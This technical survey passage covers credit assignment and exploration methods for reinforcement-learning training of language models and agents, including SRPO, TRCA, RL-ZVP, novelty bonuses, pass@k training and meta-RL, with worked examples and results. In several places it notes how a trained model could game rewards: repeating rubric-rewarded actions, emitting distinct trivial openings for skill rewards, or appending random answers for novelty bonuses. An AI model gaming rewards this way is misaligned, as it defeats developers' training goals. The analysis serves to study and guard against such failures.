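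In the experiments, SRPO used four complete answers and four continuations per problem, while GRPO used eight complete answers. After training on 400 competition problems, SRPO had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks with a 14-billion-parameter model and on six of ten with a 7-billion-parameter model. Resetting to a random step did about as well as GRPO, which suggests that the choice of step matters. On coding problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times faster.

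The larger model's score on new competition problems like those used in training was 26.0% before training, 25.0% after GRPO and 25.5% after SRPO. Its largest gains were on other tasks, such as commonsense questions, where the score rose from 65.8% to 80.6%. The maths results are therefore not evidence that SRPO makes very hard problems solvable.

### Judging the steps with other information

A process reward model is a network that scores each reasoning step. It learns to predict labels on earlier answers, which people or software can produce. According to Zhang, Math-Shepherd labels a step correct if enough continuations from it reach the right answer. Once trained, the network can score new steps without running any continuations. It could give the correct counts in the answer of 477 a higher score than the faulty subtraction, even if the current model always fails when it continues from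 those counts.

If the model that writes the continuations fails a hard problem every time, every step gets the same bad label, even the correct ones. The network then has to apply what it learned from easier problems, and its scores become less reliable the more the new problems differ from those.

The way training combines the scores also matters. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for a total of 1.8. Adding five harmless restatements that score 0.9 each raises the total to 6.3 without correcting the mistake. PURE, another method in Zhang's survey, uses the lowest score among the current and later steps instead of the sum. Adding the restatements then brings no benefit, because the lowest score is still 0.1. But one mistakenly low score can do more damage under this rule.

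The environment's response to an agent's action often shows whether the action achieved something. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled episodes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model on several long tasks. The model failed in 96.5% of the episodes, and 85.6% of the episode groups contained no success. Yet human annotators and a language-model judge found useful signs, such as validity or measurable progress, in 72.2% of the actions in failed episodes.

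TRCA turns these signs into rewards with a rubric, a list of conditions that a language model writes for each type of task before training. Some conditions reward finding relevant information or completing part of the task, and others penalize actions that the environment cannot execute. During training, software checks the conditions against what changed after each action, without further calls to a judge.

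Suppose an agent must heat a mug and put it on a desk. Four conditions for progress share a reward of 1, so each is worth 0.25, and picking up the mug meets one of them. TRCA gives 20% weight to a reward that the agent earns every time it meets a condition and 80% to a reward that it earns only the first time. The first time the agent picks up the mug, it gets 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.25. If it puts the mug down and picks it up again, it gets 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. TRCA then compares the rewards that follow each action, including these, with those that follow other actions in similar situations. If no episode succeeds, the advantage for the whole episode is zero and the training signal comes from the step rewards.

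On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a 92.0% success rate with TRCA and 77.9% with GRPO. GraphGPO, a competing method that builds step credit from successful episodes, reached 91.7%, so the rubric had hardly any advantage over it by the end of training. The rubric sped up learning compared with GRPO. On tasks involving two objects, TRCA reached 69.2% after 3,840 episodes, while GRPO was at 46.7% after 6,400.

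The rubric's information comes from the model that wrote it and from the environment, not from the final grader, so it is useful when the grader is too coarse. But the model being trained learns whatever the conditions reward. In the mug example, repeatedly picking up the mug and putting it down still earns a little each time, and meeting a condition irrelevant to success would earn as much as meeting an essential one.

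A language model can also judge the steps after seeing how the episode went. In *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), one model reads the rest of an episode and writes advice for each situation the agent met. The agent's model then computes the probability of each action with and without that advice. Up to a scale factor and a correction that is the same for every action, the credit is

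$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s,\text{advice})}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

If the advice raises the probability of an action from 0.2 to 0.6, the log-ratio is log 3 = 1.10. If it lowers another action's probability from 0.8 to 0.4, the log-ratio is −0.69. Training moves the model towards the choices it makes with the advice. This is a form of self-distillation.

The paper proves that for any two policies, this log-ratio is proportional to the advantage under some reward function. It doesn't show that this reward function matches the real task, so the proof applies equally to bad advice. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

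In four types of grid-world task, a 3-billion-parameter model acted and GPT-4o mini wrote the advice. The smaller model reached about the same success rates as a similar-sized model trained with PPO, with roughly a tenth of the interaction. It also beat GPT-4o mini, which solved at most 40% of any task type when it acted itself. A final stage of training used the real rewards, so the advice doesn't account for the whole result. Reinforcing whole episodes according to their reward worked well on only one task type, where the model already succeeded 25% of the time.

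In another test, the advice only recommended keeping or changing an action, and the researchers deliberately made some of it wrong. Training still worked when 70% of the advice was right (random advice would be right 50% of the time). These mistakes were random, so they could partly cancel out, whereas a judge that misunderstands a task repeats the same mistake every time. The judge also sees the reward, so if a broken grader marks a correct solution as a failure, the judge may look for faults in good steps.

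### Using the sign of the shared reward

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, propose a method that needs no judge and no extra continuations. RL-ZVP treats groups with mixed rewards as GRPO does, but it reinforces every answer in an all-correct group and penalizes every answer in an all-wrong one. Its advantage for the token at position $t$ is

$$\hat A_t=\begin{cases}\alpha H_t & \text{if every answer is correct,}\\[2pt]-\alpha\,(\max_k H_k-H_t) & \text{if every answer is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

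Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's choice at that position, the maximum is over all positions in the same answer, and $\alpha$ is a scale factor, usually 0.1. Suppose an answer has three tokens with entropies of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0. Their advantages are +0.01, +0.05 and +0.20 in an all-correct group, and −0.19, −0.15 and 0 in an all-wrong group.

The idea is that high entropy marks the points where the model chooses between lines of reasoning. Reinforcing these choices should do more than reinforcing routine text, and not penalizing them after a failure lets the model try them again. Yu and colleagues found some support for the first claim. Randomly replacing the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy reduced accuracy over 3.5 times as much as replacing the 5% with the lowest. This shows where a change is likely to affect the answer, but not whether the model's original choice was good.

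RL-ZVP improved average accuracy on six maths benchmarks over GRPO by 2.8 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 5.2 points with an 8-billion-parameter model. With a different training set, the gains were about 1.6 and 3.2 points. In tests with the smaller model on three of the benchmarks, the results depended on the details of the method.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
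| GRPO | 46.8% |
| RL-ZVP, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | 49.9% |
| Same, without all-wrong groups | 47.8% |
| Same, without all-correct groups | 47.3% |
| Advantages of +1 and −1 instead of entropy weights | 46.9% |
| RL-ZVP, $\alpha$ = 0.05 | 46.8% |
| RL-ZVP, $\alpha$ = 0.3 | 45.8% |

Only some settings of $\alpha$ clearly beat GRPO, so a developer should expect to tune it. The paper compared the settings on benchmarks that it also used for its main results, so the gain may be smaller on new problems.

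With a sound grader, an all-correct group does contain information. If $p$ is the model's success rate on a problem, the average gradient of the log-probability over its correct answers is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\mid y\text{ correct}\big]=\nabla_\theta\log p=\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p}.$$

Making the answers in an all-correct group more likely also makes the model's occasional mistakes less likely. Penalizing wrong answers gives an average gradient of $\nabla_\theta p/(1-p)$. This is typically tiny if the model almost never succeeds, because ruling out a few wrong answers gives very little information about the right one. RL-ZVP's entropy weights change the average gradients somewhat in both cases, but they cannot add knowledge of the correct answer.

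This information comes from the level of the reward. GRPO would make the same update if failures earned 1 and successes earned 2. RL-ZVP checks only whether the shared reward is above zero, so with those rewards it would reinforce all-wrong groups. With a grader that accepts everything, RL-ZVP reinforces whatever the model writes, most strongly where the model was least certain. As with any constant reward without a baseline, these updates cancel on average but make the policy drift in a single run.

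When a blind grader rejects everything, the penalty depends on the highest entropy anywhere in the answer, including the part the model has not yet written. The average update therefore favours answers without very uncertain moments, whether or not they are good. EP-GRPO has a similar weakness because it also uses the sign of the raw reward when a group's rewards are equal. It combines that sign with how far the model has moved from its reference version, so a grader that accepts everything could reinforce earlier drift. Either method should be used only after the grader has passed its tests on known good and bad answers.

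### Checking step credit by intervention

The most direct check, used in the server example, is to restore the situation just before a step and compare the original action with an alternative. Zhang points out that the result depends on the choice of alternative. Suppose continuations succeed 10% of the time after step 2 of the counting answer, 2% after a typical second step by the same model, and 15% after a stronger model's second step. The credit for step 2 is then +0.08 compared with the same model's typical step and −0.05 compared with the stronger model's step. The first comparison is more relevant to training because it measures the step against what the model would otherwise have done.

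Detecting a small effect takes many continuations. With 100 on each side, the difference between success rates of 10% and 2% is about two and a half times its standard error. With ten on each side, the most likely result is one success against none, which could easily be luck. If every continuation fails on both sides, the test can't show whether the credit is right. The developer then has to check the method on easier versions of the task and assume that the result carries over.

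Some of the methods above have passed a partial check. The retrospective method's simplest test is a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other, where researchers can calculate every action's true advantage. With ten episodes, the method estimated these advantages about as accurately as averaging returns over 1,000 episodes. However, giving advice is much easier in a corridor than in a software project.

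Samanta and colleagues compared SRPO's reset points on coding problems with the first error that Claude Opus 4.5 found. About half of the reset points were at or before that error. From these points, at least one of four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% from later points. These success rates are stronger evidence than the agreement between two models, because they come from running the continuations. Even from points at or before the error, though, all four continuations usually failed.

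Zhang and colleagues found that 72.2% of actions in failed episodes were useful, as judged by people and a language model. These judgements show that the steps looked reasonable, not that they raised the chance of success. Higher final accuracy doesn't show this either, since a method can also help by making larger updates or using more groups. A useful control is to train with the same credits shuffled among the steps of each episode. If this works equally well, the gain doesn't come from knowing which steps mattered.

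## Exploring until a different reward turns up

If even new continuations all fail, the learner first has to find an episode that earns a different reward. Exploration can find one only if some behaviour would earn a different reward and the learner can reach that behaviour within its budget. A blind grader rules this out because it gives every behaviour the same reward. If the grader works, success depends on how long the search takes.

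### Twenty choices and one reward

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a boat that starts at the top left of a grid, here with 20 rows and 20 columns. Every move takes the boat down one row and one column to the left or right. Each cell has two buttons, one for each direction, but which button does which varies from cell to cell. A chest in the bottom right corner opens only if the learner chooses right all 20 times. A learner that presses buttons at random does this with probability $1/2^{20}$, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average.

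A learner that remembers what each button did can open the chest much faster than one that presses at random. The boat can reach 210 cells, which have 420 buttons between them. If the learner steers to an untried button in every episode, it will open the chest within 420 episodes. With $N$ rows the limit is $N(N+1)$ episodes, while random pressing takes $2^N$ on average. For 50 rows, the limit is 2,550 episodes, and random pressing averages about $10^{15}$. A learner that knows it should head for the corner needs at most 20 episodes in the 20-row grid, and 10.5 on average.

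This works because many routes lead to the same few cells. Suppose instead that the 20 choices spell a binary password, and the only feedback is whether the whole password is right. Each wrong guess then rules out only one password. Even a learner that never repeats a guess needs about half a million attempts on average.

Generating text is more like the password example, because each new opening creates a new situation. Exploration methods for language models therefore need a way to treat many different texts as the same, for example by comparing only their final answers.

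### Deep exploration

Osband and colleagues use "deep exploration" for methods that consider both what an action reveals immediately and what it lets the learner find out later. In their version of the grid, each move to the right along the diagonal gives a reward of −0.0005. The chest is equally likely to hold treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. Until the learner opens the chest, the only differences in reward are the small penalties for moving toward it.

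| How the learner explores | What happens | Expected episodes with $N$ choices |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action that looks best | avoids the chest, whose expected value is 0 | never learns |
| Deviates from that action at random | needs a long run of lucky deviations | about $2^N$ |
| Seeks only immediate information | turns left once it knows the first cell's buttons | never learns |
| Assumes treasure until it finds out otherwise | heads for the chest in every episode | at most $N$ |
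| Picks one plausible belief at random per episode | heads for the chest in about half of the episodes | at most $2N$ |

Plain GRPO explores through random deviations because it samples each token separately from the policy. A higher temperature produces more deviations but doesn't coordinate 20 of them. The last method in the table can coordinate them because it keeps one belief for the whole episode.

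### Exploring before there is a reward

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) split learning into two phases. In the first, the learner explores by running episodes without any reward. In the second, it receives a reward function and must work out a good policy from the recorded episodes alone.

Their algorithm takes each situation and time step in turn, invents a reward of 1 for being there at that time, and learns policies that get there. It then runs these policies in random order to record a large set of episodes. From the records it estimates what each action does, and it uses these estimates to plan for whatever reward function it receives. With high probability, the resulting policies are within $\epsilon$ of the best possible total reward. The main term in the number of episodes this takes is

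$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{H^5S^2A}{\epsilon^2}\right),$$

where $S$ is the number of situations, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps per episode, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The same records work for any number of reward functions. The algorithm can neglect situations that no policy is likely to reach, because they hardly affect the total reward.

Jin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every method needs at least about $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes, which is $S$ times as many as when the reward is known from the start. The guarantee describes how the number of episodes grows in large environments. For a 20 by 20 grid, the full bound is far above the million episodes that random pressing takes.

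The first phase doesn't use the grader, so a grader that gives every episode the same reward can't harm it. If a developer repairs the grader later, the recorded episodes are still useful.

A bound that grows with the number of situations doesn't help with text, which has too many situations to visit. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2020) gives a bound that grows instead with the number of features that describe a situation. This bound holds if both the rewards and the effects of actions are linear in the features. If only the value of the best policy is linear, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially.

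### Paying the learner for novelty

In practice, developers usually add a bonus to the reward when the learner reaches something new. In the simplest version, the software counts how often the learner has taken each action in each situation. After each episode, it adds a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the $n$th time and trains on the total. The first time earns a bonus of 1, and the hundredth earns 0.1. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a later method with a bonus of $1/n$, which shrinks faster and led to a tighter bound for reward-free exploration.

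The bonus creates differences in reward where the task has none, which, as Arumugam and colleagues point out, relieves information sparsity. But the new information is about novelty, so the learner gets better at finding new things. That helps only if seeking novelty leads it to the task's reward. It does in the grid, which has only 210 cells, one of them containing the chest. In a larger environment, the learner could keep finding new but useless situations for the whole run.

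Counting also fails when situations rarely repeat, as with camera images or long texts. Random network distillation, introduced by Yuri Burda and colleagues in 2018, uses prediction error instead. One network has random weights that never change. A second network learns to predict the first one's output for each situation the learner visits. Its error becomes small for familiar situations but stays large for unfamiliar ones, so the error can serve as the bonus.

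An older kind of bonus rewards errors in predicting what the learner will see next. It has a well-known failure called the noisy TV. If a television shows random pictures, the learner can never predict the next one, so it keeps earning a bonus for watching. When Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let the learner change the channel, learning to reach the goal became much slower. Random network distillation avoids part of this problem, because its target for any given picture is fixed and the second network can learn it. An endless stream of new pictures would still earn bonuses. Random strings of text could cause the same problem in a language model.

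Skill discovery goes further and uses no task reward. In DIAYN, which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, the learner receives a random skill number at the start of each episode. A second network predicts the number from the situations the learner visits, and the learner's reward rises with the probability the network gives to the correct number. With eight skills, a random guess has a 1/8 chance of being right. If the network gives the correct number a probability of 1/2, the reward is log(0.5/0.125) = 1.39, and if it gives only 1/8, the reward is zero.

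Simulated robots trained this way learned to run forwards, run backwards and do flips. A developer can then try each skill on the real task, which may produce the first success. But the skills only have to be distinguishable, so a language model could earn the full reward by starting its answers with a different word for each of eight skills.

### Returning before exploring

A learner driven by bonuses may stop returning to a promising place once it has used up the bonus along the route, even if it hasn't explored what lies beyond. Random actions can also throw it off course on the way back. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore (2019) to avoid both problems. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping similar screens together. It picks one, restores the game to that point, explores from there with random actions, and adds anything new to the archive. A later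 stage trains a policy to reproduce the best routes reliably.

The standard test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. A 2015 learner that explored by sometimes acting at random scored zero. Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points, nearly four times the previous best, and over 650,000 when given some built-in knowledge of the game. Go-Explore's first stage relied on saving and restoring exact game states, which is easy in an emulator.

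### What language models do before the first success

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists 14 recent attempts to add exploration to language-model training, five of which use entropy bonuses. Exploration methods behave very differently on a prompt that the model has never solved.

| Method | Effect when every answer to a prompt has failed |
|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | makes the model's choices more random |
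| Bonus for rare final answers | favours wrong answers that have come up less often |
| Bonus for unusual hidden states | favours wrong answers unlike the others |
| Novelty bonus for correct answers only | none |
| Training for pass@k | none |
| Restarting from a promising opening | none until a continuation succeeds |
| Sampling different strategies | no direct reward, but more varied attempts |

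Qu and colleagues tried an entropy bonus on the maths problems that their model had failed 128 times. The share of problems with at least one success in eight attempts stayed close to that of plain reinforcement learning. The model's entropy rose sharply early in training and stayed high. Relaxing the clipping limit, so that rare successes could change the policy more, also raised entropy but didn't help the model solve more problems. We would expect this from the grid, since adding randomness at every token is still random deviation.

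**Counting final answers.** In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) apply visit counts to final answers. This is practical because the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers per maths question on average, even with many samples. The bonus for answer $a$ to question $x$ is

$$b(x,a)=\min\left\{1,\sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\},$$

where $N(x,a)$ is how often the model has given that answer. Suppose that in the counting problem, 533 has come up 100 times, 477 four times and 500 once. Their bonuses are 0.1, 0.5 and 1, so the guess of 500 gets more than the near miss of 477. The bonus can still help by moving the model away from 533, and if the model ever reaches 467, the grader's reward takes over.

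A model could earn this bonus by putting a random number after the same reasoning as before. To prevent this, Song and colleagues exclude the final answer from the update, so the bonus changes only the reasoning.

With this bonus, the models solved more training questions than with GRPO, but they didn't consistently do better on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus rewarded the models for revisiting answers already known to be wrong. A second version of the bonus subtracts a constant. If the constant is 0.5, an answer earns a bonus until its fourth appearance and a penalty after that. This version had the best test results in most settings. It drops the bonus when every answer in a group is correct, because it would otherwise penalize the right answer for being common.

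A third version penalizes repeated answers within the same group. On unsolved questions, its eight attempts contained 5.4 different answers on average, compared with 4.8 for GRPO and 4.9 for the second version. The third version solved fewer training questions than the second, but the trained model gave more varied answers in tests.

Song and colleagues also found a reason not to just wait for a lucky success. At first, GRPO solved training questions faster than repeated sampling from the untrained model, but repeated sampling eventually solved more questions with the same number of samples. The GRPO-trained model's answers had become less varied even on unsolved questions, where the reward gradient was zero. The model uses the same weights for every question, so settling on answers to solved questions also makes it explore less on the others.

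**Comparing hidden states.** Counting doesn't work for programs or proofs, which rarely come out the same twice. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, average the model's last-layer activations over an answer to get a vector $\bar h_i$, then give the answer a reward of

$$r_i+\beta\,\bar h_i^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bar h_i,\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_j \bar h_j\bar h_j^{\top}.$$

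The second term is large when the vector points in a direction that few other answers in the group share. Suppose that $\lambda=1$ and that all eight answers in a group have vectors of length 1, seven of them identical and the eighth at right angles to the rest. The seven get a bonus of $\beta/8$ each and the eighth gets $\beta/2$. The bonus therefore works much like one based on counts, except that it treats similar answers as repeats.

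If all eight answers fail, the size of $\beta$ has no effect, because the bonuses are the only differences in reward and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels $\beta$. The unusual wrong answer then has as much influence as a lone correct answer would, unless the developer adds the bonus after the division or removes the division.

Despite this risk, the method worked well on problems that the model could sometimes solve. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus solved as many problems with 80 attempts per problem as a GRPO-trained one with 256. The gains were smaller with few attempts. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses the same bonus for tasks without checkable answers. It standardizes the bonus separately and gives it a weight of 0.1.

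*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) rewards novelty only when an answer is correct, and adds the bonus after GRPO's normalization. The bonus is one minus the answer's greatest similarity to other recorded answers to the same prompt. In an all-correct group, the most unusual answer is therefore reinforced most strongly. In an all-wrong group, no answer gets a bonus, which avoids rewarding unusual wrong answers but means that every answer still earns the same reward.

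### Training for one success in several attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, train for it directly. In the version used in their experiments, wrong answers get no credit. A correct answer gets credit for each set of $k$ answers in which it is the only correct one. If $c$ of the $n$ answers in a group are correct, each correct answer gets

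$$\binom{n-c}{k-1}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

| Correct answers out of 8, with $k=4$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for each correct answer | – | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0 |

Training therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves and ignores those it nearly always solves, but it cannot assign credit when no answer is correct.

The difference can be large when successes are rare but do occur. Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B on easy puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a visual reasoning benchmark, with 16 attempts per puzzle. The model solved 12% of the training puzzles at least once during ordinary training and 84% during training with $k=8$. On new puzzles, single attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time after ordinary training and 26.7% after training with $k=8$. Training with an entropy bonus gave 24.7% and 4.0% on the same two measures.

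On standard maths problems, training with $k=8$ raised the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts from 42.6% to 48.4% but lowered single-attempt accuracy from 22.2% to 20.7%. Starting with $k=8$ and switching to $k=1$ after 1,500 steps avoided this loss.

Qu and colleagues found the opposite on their hard problems, where raising $k$ consistently lowered both the average reward and the share of solvable problems. The results are compatible if the puzzles gave the model occasional successes to learn from and most of the maths problems didn't. Prakash and Buvanesh also found that best-of-N training didn't work on the star graphs, but adding easier tasks did.

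Randomly rewarding failed answers isn't a good substitute either. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that doing so could make models worse, while training for pass@k kept entropy high.

### Choosing where and how to search

When a prompt has no successes, Hu and colleagues use a method much like Go-Explore's. They collect the openings of the failed answers, pick one that the model wrote with low average entropy, and have the model continue from it in a later batch. The model's overall success rate is an average of its success rates from each opening, so at least one opening must be as good as starting afresh, but finding it is difficult. Across 600 openings from hard problems, low entropy was the best of the 21 signals tested, but its absolute correlation with the chance of success was only 0.23.

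| Change compared with GRPO, 1.7B model | One attempt | At least one success in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts only | +0.9 points | −1.2 points |
| Novelty bonus only | +4.0 points | +4.2 points |
| Both | +4.9 points | +6.8 points |

Most of the gain came from the bonus for correct answers. Restarts alone reduced the range of problems the model could solve, perhaps because they kept returning to similar openings. Restarts seem to work better when the bonus has made the openings more varied.

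For agents, different text often has the same effect. A phone agent sampled at a high temperature may tap the same button in eight slightly different places. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) have the model write a short strategy before each action. They sample the strategy at a high temperature and the action at a lower one. In the counting problem, one strategy might be to subtract the overlap and another to count in blocks of 15. Sometimes the prompt includes a strategy that failed earlier, with an instruction to criticize it and propose a different one.

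In a test on 606 hard programming problems, the untrained model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts, and doubling the number of attempts didn't help. After training with strategies, it solved 73% in a single attempt. The best competing method reached 64%. An entropy bonus and random network distillation made the model's text more varied, but neither solved more than 69% of the problems. On new programming problems, single-attempt success was 29.2% with strategies, 22.0% with GRPO and 13.5% before training.

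These results are some of the best evidence that exploration can find solutions that repeated sampling misses. However, when a program failed, the prompt for the next strategy could include its error messages and failed tests, which gave the model more information than the reward alone. Removing the failed strategies hurt performance more than removing the successful ones, so part of the gain probably came from this feedback.

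A cruder novelty bonus helped a search agent much less. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), an episode earned an extra 0.1 if the agent retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other episode in the batch had retrieved. The agent could then solve four problems that the untrained model couldn't, but it could no longer solve three others that the untrained model could. Reinforcement learning without the bonus gained more. The untrained agent already made 40 to 45 different series of searches per problem, so a lack of variety probably wasn't holding it back.

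Writing strategies also requires some initial ability. When Szot and colleagues tested a 600-million-parameter model, its success on the hardest problems stayed close to zero with or without strategies. They used reflection on failed strategies only during training, so these experiments don't show whether a model can learn to explore across its own attempts once training is over.

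## Practising within an episode

An agent can use part of an episode to practise, taking actions that earn no reward themselves but may improve what it does later. In the counting problem, the model could first count the multiples of 3 or 5 up to 30, check the result by listing them, and then answer the real question. Training strengthens this habit only if practising changes a reward used in the update.

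### Four doors

Suppose an agent faces four doors with a prize behind one of them, chosen at random for each episode. In the first step, it can look through a window that shows where the prize is, or do nothing. In the second step, it opens a door and earns 1 if the prize is there. Looking itself earns no reward, but an agent that looks always finds the prize, while one that guesses finds it 25% of the time. The credit for looking is the difference between the two average returns, which is 0.75.

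| How the update treats the second step | Return after looking | Return after doing nothing | Credit for looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the reward in full | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Discounts the reward by 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.675 |
| Ignores the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counts it in full, but the grader always gives 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

GRPO normally applies the full final reward to every token, so it can reinforce practice without any changes. If two episodes in a group of four look and succeed while the other two guess without looking and fail, looking gets an advantage of +1 and not looking gets −1. Discounting the reward at every step is a bigger problem in long episodes. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that arrives 50 steps after the practice counts for 0.5% of its value.

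Practice can also end a run of uniform failures. With 1,000 doors, a guess succeeds 0.1% of the time, so 0.8% of groups of eight episodes contain a success. If the agent looks through the window in one episode out of 100, that share rises to 8.5%. If it never looks, training can't reinforce looking, and the exploration problem remains.

The agent must also use what it sees. Suppose that after looking, it opens the right one of four doors with probability $u$ and otherwise guesses. Looking then raises its success rate by $0.75u$. If looking also reduces the reward by 0.1, it is worthwhile only when $u$ is above about 13%. An untrained agent may well be below that. If so, training teaches it to stop looking before it can learn to use the information.

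### Memory across episodes

Meta-reinforcement learning lets an agent practise in one episode and benefit in the next. A trial consists of several episodes on the same task, and the agent remembers the earlier ones. Training optimizes reward over the whole trial. The task changes between trials, so memorizing one solution doesn't help. In the door example, the prize would stay behind the same door for a whole trial and then move.

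In 2016, Yan Duan and colleagues introduced a simple version called RL², and Jane Wang and colleagues published a similar method. A recurrent neural network carries memory from one episode to the next, while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights over many trials. After training, the agent can adapt to a new task through its memory, with its weights fixed. Later, VariBAD added an estimate of which task the agent is facing, and HyperX added a novelty bonus that falls to zero during training.

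Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that these methods can fail on very simple tasks if exploring lowers reward at first. In one test, the agent could play a row of slot machines 100 times. The first machine always paid 0.5, and the others paid 0 on average, though some paid much more. Exploring is worthwhile only if the agent then reliably returns to the best machine, which an untrained agent doesn't do. In four of five runs, RL² learned to play only the first machine and earned exactly 50. When the first machine paid 0 instead, so that exploring didn't lower the expected reward, RL² learned to explore well.

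Norman and Clune's solution is to train one policy to explore and another to exploit. The exploring policy gets no credit or blame for its own rewards. It learns from an episode only if the exploiting policy then improves on its own earlier results in that trial. After training, the developer tests how many exploring episodes should come before the switch to exploiting. This method, First-Explore, earned 127.7 on the slot machines, compared with an average of 56.1 for RL² and 123.3 for Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm for such problems. In a maze where most of the possible prizes were penalties, it averaged 0.47 out of a possible 0.64, while RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot and earned 0.

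Other methods, such as DREAM and MetaCURE, optimize only the reward of the last episode in a trial, so mistakes in earlier episodes also don't reduce the reward being optimized. This is useful when those mistakes are harmless. Norman and Clune warn that a cooking robot trained to explore this way could damage a kitchen, because penalties hardly affect its exploration policy.

### An unrewarded opening period

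In *Free-Play Periods for RL Agents*, the writer Gwern proposes a similar change within a single episode. The reward is always 0 for the first $n$ steps, and then the normal rewards begin. Gwern's proposal could have helped Dactyl, a robot hand that learned to turn a Rubik's cube. Each episode began with the cube already in the hand, and dropping it brought a large penalty, so the hand had no chance to stretch and shake its fingers to find out how they moved. During a free-play period, it could try these movements without being penalised.

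The opening steps still get credit, because they affect later rewards. If shaking a finger helps the robot to turn the cube, the later rewards reinforce the shaking. In the door example, free play would remove the 0.1 penalty for looking, so looking would increase the total reward if the agent used the information at all. But free play wouldn't change the last two rows of the table. If the rest of the episode earns a constant reward too, the whole episode is in effect a free-play period, and the agent has no reason to use it well.

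The proposal includes no experiment, and it has two limits. First, setting a penalty to zero doesn't undo the damage, so a cube dropped during free play stays on the floor unless a simulator resets the episode. Second, free play trains the agent to learn within one episode, but not to sacrifice that episode to do better in future ones, as deep exploration sometimes requires.

### Language models that learn from their own attempts

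Language models already have a memory that can carry information between episodes, because earlier attempts can stay in the prompt. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, used this to train agents on trials of up to three episodes. After a failed episode, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and both the attempt and the reflection go into the prompt for the next one. Their method, LaMer, gives an action at step $t$ of episode $n$ the return

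$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}.$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the return from that step to the end of the same episode, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the full return of a later episode, and $N$ is the number of episodes in the trial. The discount $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, normally 0.6, sets the weight given to later episodes. The reflections are also actions, and training reinforces them when the next episode goes well.

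The discount, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, can determine whether an agent learns to look through the window before choosing a door. Suppose that looking takes a whole episode and that a trial ends at the first success, as in LaMer. An agent that looks first succeeds in the second episode, for a return of $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$. An agent that tries a different door each time has a 25% chance of succeeding in each of the three episodes, so its return is $0.25(1+\gamma_{\text{traj}}+\gamma_{\text{traj}}^2)$. Looking is better with a discount of 0.6 (0.60 against 0.49), but guessing is better with 0.3 (0.35 against 0.30). The two returns are equal at about 0.38, so a lower setting would train the agent not to look.

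Jiang and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model to compare LaMer with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO designed for agents. The tasks were Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper and WebShop (a simulated online shop).

| Success rate | Sokoban, first attempt | Sokoban, within three | Minesweeper, first attempt | Minesweeper, within three | WebShop, first attempt | WebShop, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
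| Before training | 6.8% | 12.9% | 4.5% | 8.6% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| GiGPO | 41.6% | 44.1% | 52.0% | 55.1% | 73.4% | 75.2% |
| LaMer | 42.4% | 55.9% | 44.1% | 74.4% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

LaMer's advantage comes almost entirely from the second and third attempts. On Minesweeper and WebShop its first attempts were worse than GiGPO's, so it is a poor choice for a task that allows only one try. Both methods used 24 episodes per task for each update, but LaMer took about twice as long because the episodes of a trial have to run one after another.

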